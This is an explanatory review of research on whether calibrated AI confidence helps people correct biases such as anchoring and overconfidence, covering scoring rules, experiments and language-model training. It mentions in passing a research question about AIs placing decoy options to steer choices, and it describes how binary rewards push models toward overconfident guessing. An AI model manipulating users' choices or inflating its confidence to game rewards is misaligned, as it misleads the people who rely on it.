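# Can well-calibrated AI systems reduce human cognitive biases?

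## What do calibration and cognitive bias mean?

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of claims that turn out to be right. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about eighty of them. Psychologists have used the idea for decades to study human judgment, and computer scientists now apply it to AI systems, many of which attach a probability to each answer.

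A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgment, one that tends to go in the same direction rather than vary at random. For example, people are often too sure of their answers, stick too close to the first number they hear, and accept a computer's wrong advice when their own answer was right. Some researchers argue that an AI system with well-calibrated confidence could reduce such errors, because its users would see when to rely on it and when to rely on themselves. Experiments have to test this claim, and they depend on a few definitions that are easy to mix up.

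### Calibration and discrimination

Perfect calibration is easier to reach than it sounds. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, describe a doctor who always puts the chance that a newborn is male at 50%. About half of newborns are male, so the doctor is perfectly calibrated, but the predictions are useless because they don't distinguish boys from girls. The doctor lacks discrimination, which for an AI's answers means how well its stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Some papers call this resolution or metacognitive sensitivity.

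The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability of being right and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. Stating 50% every time scores 0.25, and stating 100% for answers that are always wrong scores 1.

Imagine three AI systems that each answer the same 100 two-option questions and get 70 right. System A reports 70% confidence in every answer. System B reports 90% confidence in fifty answers, 45 of which are right, and 50% confidence in the other fifty, 25 of which are right. System C gets the same questions right as B but overstates its confidence, reporting 99% where B reports 90% and 80% where B reports 50%.

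| AI | Stated confidence | Right answers | Brier score | Discrimination | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all 100 | 70 | 0.210 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 90% on 50, 50% on 50 | 45 and 25 | 0.170 | 0.04 | 0 |
| C | 99% on 50, 80% on 50 | 45 and 25 | 0.219 | 0.04 | 0.195 |

B's 45 right answers at 90% confidence have a squared error of 0.01 each and its five wrong ones have 0.81 each, for a total of 4.5. Its 50 answers at 50% confidence have a squared error of 0.25 each, for a total of 12.5. The two totals add up to 17, an average of 0.17 over the 100 questions.

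To see where C loses ground, split the score into parts:

Brier score = squared calibration error − discrimination + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The squared calibration error is the squared gap between stated confidence and the hit rate at that level of confidence, averaged over all answers. Discrimination is the squared gap between the hit rate at each level and the overall hit rate, averaged the same way. The last term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all three AIs, since all three get 70% right. For A, the other two terms are zero. Discrimination improves the scores of B and C by 0.04 each, but miscalibration worsens C's score by 0.049, so C scores worse than A.

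That ranking slightly undervalues C, whose confidence holds exactly as much information as B's. Anyone who learned to read C's 99% as 90% and its 80% as 50% would recover all of it, whereas reinterpreting A's constant 70% would add nothing. The three AIs can be compared this directly only because they are equally accurate. Stone and Opel warn that when confidence concerns one's own answers, accuracy itself affects measured discrimination.

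Machine-learning researchers more often report the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by stated confidence, take the absolute gap between average confidence and hit rate in each bin, and weight each gap by the bin's share of the answers. For C that is half of 0.09 plus half of 0.30, or 0.195. The measure gives no credit for discrimination, so A and B both score zero, the best possible score. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) applied the formula to people by comparing an AI's actual accuracy at each confidence level with how often participants believed it was right. They also built overconfident and underconfident AIs whose confidence separated right from wrong answers equally well, as B's and C's does.

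Suppose a user is right on 60% of the questions, regardless of how hard they are for the AI. With A, the best plan is to follow every answer and get 70 right. With B, the user can follow the fifty answers at 90% and use their own judgment on the rest, getting 45 plus 30, or 75, right. A user who believes C's stated confidence follows every answer, because 80% is higher than 60%, and gets 70 right.

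Not every paper distinguishes calibration from discrimination. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) calls a single piece of AI advice calibrated if it is right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. In the strict sense, only a set of answers can be calibrated. The paper's use of the word is closer to discrimination.

### Anchoring, overconfidence and reliance

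Anchoring means giving an initial value or answer more weight than it deserves as evidence. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, demonstrated it with a wheel of fortune, which was rigged to stop at 10 or 65, according to a retelling by Collins (2025) in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*. They spun the wheel in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The wheel's number carried no information about the United Nations, so any influence it had on the estimates was an error.

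People also anchor on numbers they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave one group of high-school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and another group the same product in ascending order. The median guess was 2,250 in the first group and 512 in the second. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upward, but by far too little.

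Anchoring is easy to confuse with confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports an existing view. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, discuss doctors whose patients suggest a serious diagnosis. A doctor who sticks with the suggestion may have given it too much weight at the start, or may have then ordered only the tests that would support it, and the final diagnosis looks the same in both cases.

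Overconfidence means being surer of one's answers than one's accuracy warrants. One way to measure it is to ask people for a range they are 98% sure contains some quantity. The true value should fall outside that range about 2% of the time, but in most of the studies Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, it did so about 30% of the time. For two-option questions, Stone and Opel describe a "hard–easy effect", in which people are overconfident on questions they get right 50–70% of the time and underconfident on those they get right 80–100% of the time. A change in a test's difficulty can therefore be mistaken for a change in how well people judge their own accuracy.

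People can make two more errors when an AI gives them advice. Overreliance, or automation bias, is following the advice when it is wrong. Underreliance, which some papers call conservatism bias, is rejecting the advice when it is right. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice.

Collins argues that deciding whether a departure from such a norm is a bias requires a model of what the person had reason to believe. For example, starting from the price of the three-bedroom house next door is a sensible way to value a four-bedroom house, even if the estimate turns out wrong. Collins also cites an argument by Griffiths and colleagues that anchoring can be "resource-rational", meaning that it is the best available strategy once the effort of thinking is taken into account. Martínez and Martínez add that an anchor can improve judgment, for instance when a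 doctor starts from how common a disease is, which people tend to neglect.

On this view a bias needs a consistent direction and also information that the person had and misused. The wheel experiment passes easily. Counts of overreliance are shakier evidence. Someone whose adviser is right nine times in ten will sensibly follow it into some errors, and the count includes those errors whether or not anything could have warned the person. (Collins doubts, for related reasons, that following AI advice is anchoring at all.)

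### Debiasing people before AI

Debiasing is any measure that reduces a systematic error of judgment. Most research on debiasing confidence concerns feedback, and the effect depends heavily on what the feedback contains. People given outcome feedback learn whether a particular answer was right. Performance feedback summarizes their whole record, for example by showing that only 70% of the answers they called 90% certain were right. Environmental feedback is information about the subject matter, such as the link between high fever and pneumonia.

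Performance feedback has the best record for improving calibration. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions each. After every session, the trainers spent five to ten minutes going over each person's calibration graph and scores with them. Nearly all the learning came right after the first review, and the later sessions added little. A shorter version with three sessions showed the same pattern. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others.

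Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, also found one sudden gain. Their participants made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions, and feedback about calibration produced the gain between the second and third sessions. Feedback about discrimination did not help, and simple outcome feedback had very little effect.

An improvement that comes all at once looks more like a general drop in confidence than a new ability to spot one's mistakes. Stone and Opel's own experiment also supports this interpretation. They asked 84 students with no background in art history to judge which of two periods an artwork came from. After 100 slides, some students got a few minutes of feedback on their own performance, some got a half-hour art-history lecture with a short quiz, and a control group got neither. All then judged another 100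 slides.

Performance feedback cut overconfidence (average confidence minus the share of correct answers) on hard slides from 0.188 to 0.106, a larger drop than in the control group, but did not change discrimination. On easy slides, students who received feedback went from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. The control group's overconfidence on easy slides also fell, but only because its accuracy rose, and the difference between the two groups' changes was not statistically significant. The lecture raised accuracy on hard slides from 57% to 71% and improved discrimination, but overconfidence on easy slides rose from 0.041 to 0.112, as students overestimated how much art history they had learned.

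Professionals seem to respond in a similar way. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial course of three to four hours. The analysts had been overconfident when estimating ranges, and they improved after the course. They had been underconfident on true-or-false questions, and the course made them more so. Improvement on one task did not predict improvement on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the training lowered the analysts' confidence but did not teach them to monitor their own judgment better. The study had no untrained comparison group, but a general drift over time would not obviously produce this pattern.

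Outcome feedback does little to improve calibration because a single result can't show whether someone's confidence was justified. A well-calibrated person who is 80% sure should still be wrong one time in five. Miscalibration shows only across many answers, and small samples are noisy. Over 20 answers at 80% confidence, luck alone typically moves the hit rate by about nine percentage points, so 14 right out of 20 could reflect overconfidence or just bad luck. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, a November 2026 preprint that tests whether people can learn calibration from an AI's probabilities, notes that trainers often need 100 or more answers to estimate one person's miscalibration. The preprint also points out that a perfectly accurate, well-calibrated AI would only ever output 0% or 100%. Those outputs would give a learner the same information as outcome feedback.

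The preprint goes further and treats outcome feedback as having failed to improve calibration, which is too strong. Kelly and Mandel list several studies in which it did help, including one where adding performance feedback brought no further improvement. In other studies they list, outcome feedback made people underconfident or contributed to hindsight bias. They also mention weather forecasters and experienced bridge players, who are very well calibrated and learn the results of their judgments promptly. Perhaps years of similar cases let people build their own tally of how often they are right.

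The remedies for anchoring are different. Martínez and Martínez suggest pausing before the final decision or considering a second reference point. They also report promising results from making doctors name alternative diagnoses before they commit to one.

### The human-first design

An experimenter needs to know what someone thought before seeing advice to tell whether the advice changed their mind. In the human-first design, participants therefore answer alone, then see the AI's advice and may revise their answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used this kind of sequence.

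In a typical study by Fregosi and colleagues, 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers, and rated their confidence in their choices. They then saw an "AI" suggestion labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and gave a final answer and a new confidence rating. The "AI" was a script that was right on exactly half the puzzles, so the experimenters could decide which errors came with high confidence.

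The measures come from comparing the first answer, the advice and the final answer. Take again a user who gets 60 of 100 two-option questions right alone, with an AI that gets 70 right, and suppose they disagree on 40:

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | 5 |
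| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 9 |

Raees and Papangelis divide the six cases of overreliance by all 40 disagreements, which gives 15%. Another common measure, relative self-reliance, counts only the 15 disagreements where the AI was wrong. The user kept their own answer in nine of them (60%) and switched to the AI's in the other 40%. Fregosi and colleagues compute automation bias as the ratio of the odds of giving up a right answer to the odds of keeping it, which is roughly two-thirds here. A value above 1 would mean people gave up right answers more often than they kept them.

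An older measure of overreliance counts every wrong final answer that matches the AI's wrong advice, whatever the user first answered. In this example, the user's first answer matched the AI's wrong answer in 15 cases. If the user keeps those answers, overreliance becomes 21 of the AI's 30 errors, or 70%, although the advice did not change the user's answer in 15 of those 21 cases. Ten of the 22 studies in the review use this older measure, so percentages from different papers are often not comparable.

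The design makes the experiment less realistic. Outside the laboratory, many people read the AI's answer before forming their own, and committing to an answer first may change how they treat the advice.

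## Why might a calibrated AI correct human biases?

Researchers have proposed several kinds of AI that would correct human biases, and calibration matters in only some of them. *BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) sets out a research agenda for AI systems that take human biases into account. It selects 20 of the roughly 200 biases that researchers have described, including anchoring and the neglect of base rates (how common something is in general), and asks how each one relates to AI. For example, an AI might notice an anchor that is likely to sway someone, or present information in a way that reduces the anchor's effect. Most of the agenda consists of open questions, including some about exploiting biases, such as whether an AI could learn to place decoys, which are deliberately worse options that change how people choose between the others.

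In a research workshop proposal, *Understanding, Mitigating, and Leveraging Cognitive Biases to Calibrate Trust*, Pareek, Boonprakong and colleagues (2026) say that AI systems should be designed to reduce the harm biases do. They also warn that AI can itself trigger biases, as when a user's first impression of a system affects every later judgment of it. Because biases mostly operate without people noticing, correcting them may reduce users' control over their decisions.

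Calibration is discussed in a separate literature on trust and truthfulness. *Truthful AI* (2021), by Evans and colleagues, is mainly about AI systems that do not lie, but it counts good calibration as part of being truthful. If an AI makes a claim with low confidence, listeners have a reason to check it. Evans and colleagues expect people's beliefs to become more accurate as a result, but they see a risk that people will trust such systems too much.

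Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, come closest to a full argument. They consider military coalitions, where an analyst may have to use an unfamiliar AI system at short notice, with no time to learn where it fails. They argue that if the system reports how uncertain it is, the analyst can adjust their trust case by case.

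### The argument in four premises

The claim that calibration corrects biases has to be pieced together from these proposals. It needs four premises:

1. The AI's confidence is informative. The AI is right more often when it reports 90% than when it reports 60%, and by about the stated amounts.
2. People read the confidence correctly. They take 80% to mean that one such answer in five will be wrong.
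3. People weigh it against their own judgment, and give each as much influence as its reliability deserves.
4. People's errors differ from the AI's, so the AI is often right in the cases where a bias leads people astray.

If all four hold, the AI will tend to disagree with people where they are biased, and they can use its confidence to judge how seriously to take each disagreement. They should then give up more of their wrong answers and keep more of their right ones.

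The first premise requires discrimination as well as calibration, meaning that the AI must also tend to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The other premises are about people, or about how people and the AI differ, and better calibration does not guarantee any of them.

Some evidence suggests that people weigh advice against their own confidence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis of cases where the AI's answer conflicted with the person's own. Each additional point of confidence before seeing the AI's answer was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting it. This is sensible if confident people are usually right, but overconfident people will resist the AI most strongly in some of the cases where they need it.

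### Four routes to better judgment

The most direct way to use an AI's stated confidence is to weight each piece of advice by it. This should reduce both overreliance and underreliance, whereas a general warning to trust the AI less would reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

An AI's confidence scores can also show people which answers to check. Tomsett and colleagues imagine an analyst using an image classifier to identify enemy vehicles. The enemy has adopted a new camouflage pattern since the classifier was trained, so the classifier reports high uncertainty, and the analyst knows to look more closely instead of accepting its label. This could counter the habit of accepting a computer's answer unchecked, though it also draws attention away from errors the AI makes with high confidence.

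The paper describes its example as somewhat contrived, and the example requires more than calibration in the usual sense. The paper distinguishes uncertainty that comes from the case itself, such as an image without enough distinguishing features, from uncertainty that comes from the AI's lack of relevant data. Researchers measure calibration on a particular set of cases, so an AI can do well on those and still be confidently wrong about a kind of vehicle it has never seen.

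Third, a calibrated AI can supply base rates. Suppose a disease affects 10 people in 1,000, and a test detects 9 of those 10 but also gives a false alarm for 89 of the 990 healthy people. Only 9 of the 98 people who test positive are ill, or about 9%, but someone who considers only the test's accuracy will guess far higher. An AI that is calibrated for these patients has to report about 9% after a positive test, because that is how often they turn out to be ill. The user therefore benefits from the base rate without having to remember it. However, the same figure would be too low at a clinic where the disease is more common.

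Finally, an AI could serve as an example of measured uncertainty for people to imitate. The preprint *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* describes how this might work. An AI's probabilities are easy to provide for every case, and they indicate which cases are hard. A learner who sees enough of them might pick up which cases deserve more certainty, or might become less sure about all of them. This is the only one of the four routes that aims to improve people's judgment after the AI is gone. However, the near-certainty of a very accurate, calibrated AI is a poor model for a beginner who is already too sure. In the preprint's experiment with 300 novices, only a display that understated the AI's accuracy improved their later calibration.

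### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what correct weighing looks like. Take a question with two answers, X and Y, that are equally likely at the outset. A person is 60% sure of X and an AI is 80% sure of Y. Both are calibrated, and their errors are independent, meaning that whichever answer is correct, one being wrong makes the other no more or less likely to be wrong. The odds then multiply:

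odds of Y = AI's odds of Y × person's odds of Y = (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 2.67

Odds of 2.67 to 1 correspond to a probability of 73%, so the person should switch to Y. (If the two answers were not equally likely at the outset, both confidences would already include the base rate, and the product would have to be divided by the initial odds to avoid counting it twice.)

The same calculation goes wrong if either confidence is inflated:

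| Situation | Y as the person computes it | Y in fact | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are calibrated | 73% | 73% | Switches to Y, correctly |
| Person is right 60% of the time but feels 90% sure | 31% | 73% | Keeps X, wrongly |
| AI reports 80% but is right 55% of the time | 73% | 45% | Switches to Y, wrongly |

In the last row, the AI's overconfidence causes the harm, and calibrating the AI would fix it. In the row above, the AI is calibrated and the person reads its confidence correctly, but they don't benefit because they are overconfident themselves. Someone who always feels 90% sure will change their mind only when the AI is more than 90% sure. So the argument that calibrated AI can correct overconfidence partly depends on people not being overconfident.

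Weighing an AI's confidence against one's own helps most when confidence varies between questions. Suppose a person is 60% sure of their answers to half the questions and 90% sure of the rest, and is right that often. The AI is 80% sure of every answer and right on 80% of each half. Alone, the person gets 75% right. If they take the AI's answer whenever they are 60% sure and keep their own whenever they are 90% sure, they get 80% of one half and 90% of the other, or 85% overall, which is better than either the person or the AI alone. A person with the same accuracy who felt 90% sure of every answer would never take the AI's and would still get 75%.

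Shared errors cause a different problem when a person and an AI agree. If their errors are independent, a person who is right on 60 of 100 questions and an AI that is right on 80 would agree on 56 and be right on 48 of those, or 86%. Now suppose the AI gets the same 60 questions right, plus 20 more. They agree on 80 questions but are both wrong on 20 of them, so their shared answer is right only 75% of the time. A person who takes the AI's agreement as independent confirmation will be too confident, and no disagreement will alert them to the 20 shared errors. An AI that learned a human bias from its training data could have this effect even if its confidence was calibrated.

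Two calibrated confidences are therefore not enough to work out the right answer. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) cites a general "no-free-lunch" result, which shows that no nontrivial fixed rule for combining two predictors' calibrated confidences can guarantee doing at least as well as the worse predictor.

### When calibrated confidence leaves no good simple rule

Experiments have found that people struggle to tell from an AI's confidence when to trust it, and sometimes decide better when that confidence is uncalibrated. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) looked for an explanation other than user error. They proved that even a rational person may have no good simple rule for using calibrated confidence.

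A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient has some confidence that treatment will help, and so does the AI. A sensible rule for deciding when to treat should be monotone, meaning that if the doctor treats at one pair of confidence levels, they also treat when one or both levels are higher. According to the theorem, in some situations every monotone rule does worse than the best possible rule, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and patients do better on average the more confident the doctor is.

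The smallest example in the proof has three levels of confidence for each side and leaves the exact probabilities open. The numbers here are one way to fill them in. Each cell stands for 100 patients and gives the share who would benefit from treatment:

| Doctor's confidence | AI reports 30% | AI reports 40% | AI reports 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | no patients | no patients |
| Medium | 10% | 70% | no patients |
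| High | 70% | 10% | 70% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated. Of the 300 patients for whom it reports 30%, for example, 90 would benefit. The doctor's confidence is informative too, as the share who would benefit rises from 10% to 40% to 50% down the rows. The best policy is to treat only the three groups in which 70% would benefit, which is the right decision for 480 of the 600 patients.

When the doctor's confidence is high, the best policy is to treat patients at an AI confidence of 30% or 70%, but not at 40%. No monotone rule can do this. The best monotone rule makes 400 right decisions. The doctor could reach the same total by ignoring their own judgment and treating only the patients for whom the AI reports 70%, so the rule gains nothing from the doctor's extra knowledge.

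The AI's confidence is right on average over all doctors' opinions, but not for each opinion separately. Among patients about whom the doctor is highly confident, the actual probability is 70% when the AI's confidence is 30%, and 10% when it is 40%. This can happen because the doctor knows things that are missing from the AI's data, such as how the patient looked in person. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that it can happen even if the AI's confidence is the right probability given everything in its data. In principle the doctor could learn this pattern, but they would have to trust the AI less as it became more confident, and few people would think to try that. The theorem shows that calibration does not rule out such situations, but not how common they are.

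### Aligning the AI with the user's own confidence

A property called human-alignment does rule them out. It requires that whenever the doctor and the AI are both at least as confident about one group of patients as about another, the share who would benefit is at least as high in the first group. The numbers in the table violate this badly. When the AI's confidence is 40%, the share who would benefit falls from 70% to 10% as the doctor's confidence rises from medium to high.

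Under perfect alignment, some monotone rule is always optimal. If the violations are small, some monotone rule is close to optimal. When a right decision counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the loss is at most two and a half times the permitted violation, so violations of up to two percentage points lower accuracy by at most five percentage points.

One way to get alignment is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the AI separately for each level of the doctor's confidence. In the example, when the doctor was highly confident, the AI would report 70%, 10% and 70% instead of 30%, 40% and 70%. The doctor could then treat whenever the AI reported more than 50%, and would get all 480 decisions right. For this to work, the doctor must state their confidence before seeing the AI's, as in the human-first design, and there must be enough past cases at each confidence level to calibrate on.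 Two doctors could also see different numbers for the same patient.

Alignment should also make it easier to learn to use an AI well. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that under perfect alignment, the best rule is to act when the AI's confidence is above a threshold that depends on the user's own confidence. With 4 levels of user confidence and 100 levels of AI confidence, the user has to learn 4 thresholds instead of 400 separate combinations. The proof assumes that users find out after every decision what the other choice would have led to, but a doctor who withholds a treatment often never learns what it would have done.

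### Does alignment help in practice?

In their 2023 paper, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also looked for signs of the effect in 15,063 existing predictions by 471 Americans, who dated paintings, detected sarcasm, recognized cities or guessed whether someone earned over $50,000, before and after seeing an AI's confidence. On all four tasks, people's confidence separated the two possible outcomes better after they saw the AI's confidence than before. It separated them better than the AI's own confidence only on the city task, which also had the best alignment. The researchers advise caution about the conclusion because the tasks differ in many other ways and the AI's calibration varied along with its alignment.

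Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) then ran an experiment that held calibration fixed, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. They recruited 703 people for an online card game, 302 of them only to supply data for realigning the AI. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black, and stated their confidence. They then saw the AI's probability of red and could revise their answers. Each probability appeared twice, once for a pile with more red cards than it implied and once for a pile with fewer by the same number, so the AI was perfectly calibrated.

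The experimenters varied alignment by changing which cards participants saw. One group saw a fair sample. A second group saw too many red cards when the pile was redder than the AI's number implied, and too few when it was less red. A third group's sample was skewed the opposite way, which produced the worst alignment, with violations of up to 20 percentage points compared with 6 for the fair sample.

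The groups differed most when participants' first guess was not the pile's majority color. In those rounds, the two better-aligned groups ended up choosing the majority color at least 15 percentage points more often than the worst-aligned group.

The theorem probably doesn't explain that gap, because the best monotone rule would have performed almost equally well in each group, according to the paper's calculations. More likely, the skewed cards in the worst-aligned group pulled people's impressions toward the AI's number, so when people guessed wrong, the AI was often wrong in the same direction. Consistent with this, the AI and the participant disagreed in more rounds in the better-aligned groups. If this explanation is right, the experiment is stronger evidence about the need for people and AI to make different errors than about alignment itself.

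A fourth group provides a cleaner test. It saw cards skewed in the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but with the AI's numbers realigned using multicalibration. The largest alignment violation fell from 20 to 12 percentage points, and participants chose the majority color about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when their first guess was already the majority color, but weak when it was not, the case in which a bias would need correcting. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger effect if more data or finer adjustments reduce the violations further.

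## Are current AI systems calibrated and unbiased enough?

Researchers can test two of the four premises largely without human participants: that the AI's confidence is informative, and that its errors differ from people's. Most recent tests use language models, the systems behind chatbots. The results depend partly on how the tester gets a confidence estimate from the model.

### Where a language model's confidence comes from

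A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter B can serve as the model's confidence in B. This works less well when the model reasons at length before answering. By then the reasoning has usually settled the answer, so the answer's tokens get a high probability even if the reasoning was wrong. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took confidence from token probabilities in a small reasoning model and found that it was far too high, with an expected calibration error of 0.36. This confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones better than any alternative they tried on that test.

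Another way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If seven out of ten match, the confidence is 70%. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and if a model makes the same mistake every time, this method will assign 100% confidence to a wrong answer.

The tester can also ask the model how sure it is, as any chatbot user can, but the reply is generated text like everything else the model writes. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), which argues for a different kind of model in high-stakes fields, says that language models have learned how people express confidence, not how often those people are right. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found some support for this. When they told models to answer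 as an expert or as a layperson, the models' stated confidence changed with the role, but their accuracy stayed about the same.

Xu and colleagues also compared the three methods on science questions at high-school, college and expert level. For Llama-3-70B, a 2024 model, the calibration error averaged about 27 percentage points for stated confidence, 17 for token probabilities and 34 for repeated sampling. This was a weak test of repeated sampling, because it used only three samples and weighted them by stated confidence.

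The models' stated confidence barely tracked how difficult the questions were. GPT-4o got 95% of high-school biology questions right but only 35% of expert chemistry questions, and its calibration error was 3 percentage points in biology and 49 in chemistry. The chemistry error fell to 16 points when the researchers asked the model to estimate how many of ten questions it could answer, without answering them. On easy questions, this method often increased the error. Llama's error on college biology rose from 1 point to 17, apparently because the model became underconfident, as people can after performance feedback.

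Developers can also correct confidence afterward. In temperature scaling, they use questions with known answers to find a single number that shrinks or stretches all of a model's probabilities. This could correct much of system C's overconfidence in the earlier example, but it would not help system A, whose confidence was the same for every answer. The correction may also fail on questions unlike the ones used to fit it.

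### Why training can make calibration worse

The first and longest phase of a language model's training favors calibration. The model predicts the next token in existing text, and its penalty depends on the probability it gave to the token that came next. Developers calculate this penalty with the logarithmic score, so a model does best by giving every token its true probability.

In preference training, people then compare answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The reward now depends on which answer the model gives, and no longer on how well its probabilities match the facts. Suppose X is the right answer to 70% of a group of questions and Y is the right answer to the other 30%, and the model can't tell the two cases apart. If raters reward only right answers, giving X 70% of the time and Y 30% of the time earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average. Always giving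 X earns 0.70. Training therefore pushes the probability of X toward 100%, although X is right only 70% of the time. If raters also like confident wording, the model will learn to sound more confident too.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 contains the best-known example of post-training making a model less calibrated. Before post-training, the model's probabilities on multiple-choice exam questions closely matched its accuracy, but afterward the match was clearly worse.

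Reasoning models also undergo reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Damani and colleagues cite several studies in which such training made models more overconfident, and *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to describe their own behavior accurately, draws the same conclusion from the literature. Benchmarks that count only right answers also encourage guessing. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, OpenAI researchers have proposed penalizing errors more heavily than admissions of uncertainty.

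### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward itself. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the second term is the Brier score for that answer. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q², which is highest when the stated confidence q equals p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.49 for stating 70%, 0.40 for stating 100%, and 0.45 for stating 50%. When q equals p, the expected reward is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

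Some proper scoring rules, which reward reporting true probabilities, would fail here. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the penalty has to be bounded, and the logarithmic score is not. If it replaced the Brier score in the formula, a certainly wrong answer given with 0% confidence would score 0, while a serious attempt with a 50% chance of success would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 at best. A useless answer would therefore score better than a serious attempt whenever the chance of success was below about 65%.

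The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets covering trivia, math, science and common sense. In the table, discrimination is the chance that the model assigns higher confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means the confidence is uninformative.

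| Training | HotpotQA: right | Calibration error | Discrimination | Other tests: right | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, plus a second model trained to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

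The new reward barely reduced accuracy and improved both calibration and discrimination. In a separate math experiment, it cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. Most of the benefit came from the reward. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

On unfamiliar kinds of questions, though, the model's stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average. It also sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers to the same question, so the total exceeded 100%.

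### What developers ask of their models

Under Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, Claude should be calibrated, acknowledging when it doesn't know something and conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists calibration, truthfulness and non-deception as parts of honesty under the constitution. Mythos Preview did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every honesty measure in the card. The card also covers resistance to false premises and to pressure to give in.

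In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to express uncertainty where it matters, usually in everyday language. It ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst, as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The reward that Damani and colleagues used produces the same order. If a hedge counts as 50% confidence and no answer counts as a wrong answer given with 0% confidence, the five outcomes earn 1, 0.75, 0, −0.25 and −1.

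### How well calibrated are recent models?

On easy questions, several leading models come close. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six of them 102 questions about charts:

| Model | Right answers | Average stated confidence | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3% | −7.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.1% | 97.9% | +0.8 |
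| Qwen3.8-Max | 96.1% | 89.9% | −6.2 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 95.1% | 93.6% | −1.5 |
| Grok-4.6 | 94.1% | 88.7% | −5.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 97.8% | +13.5 |

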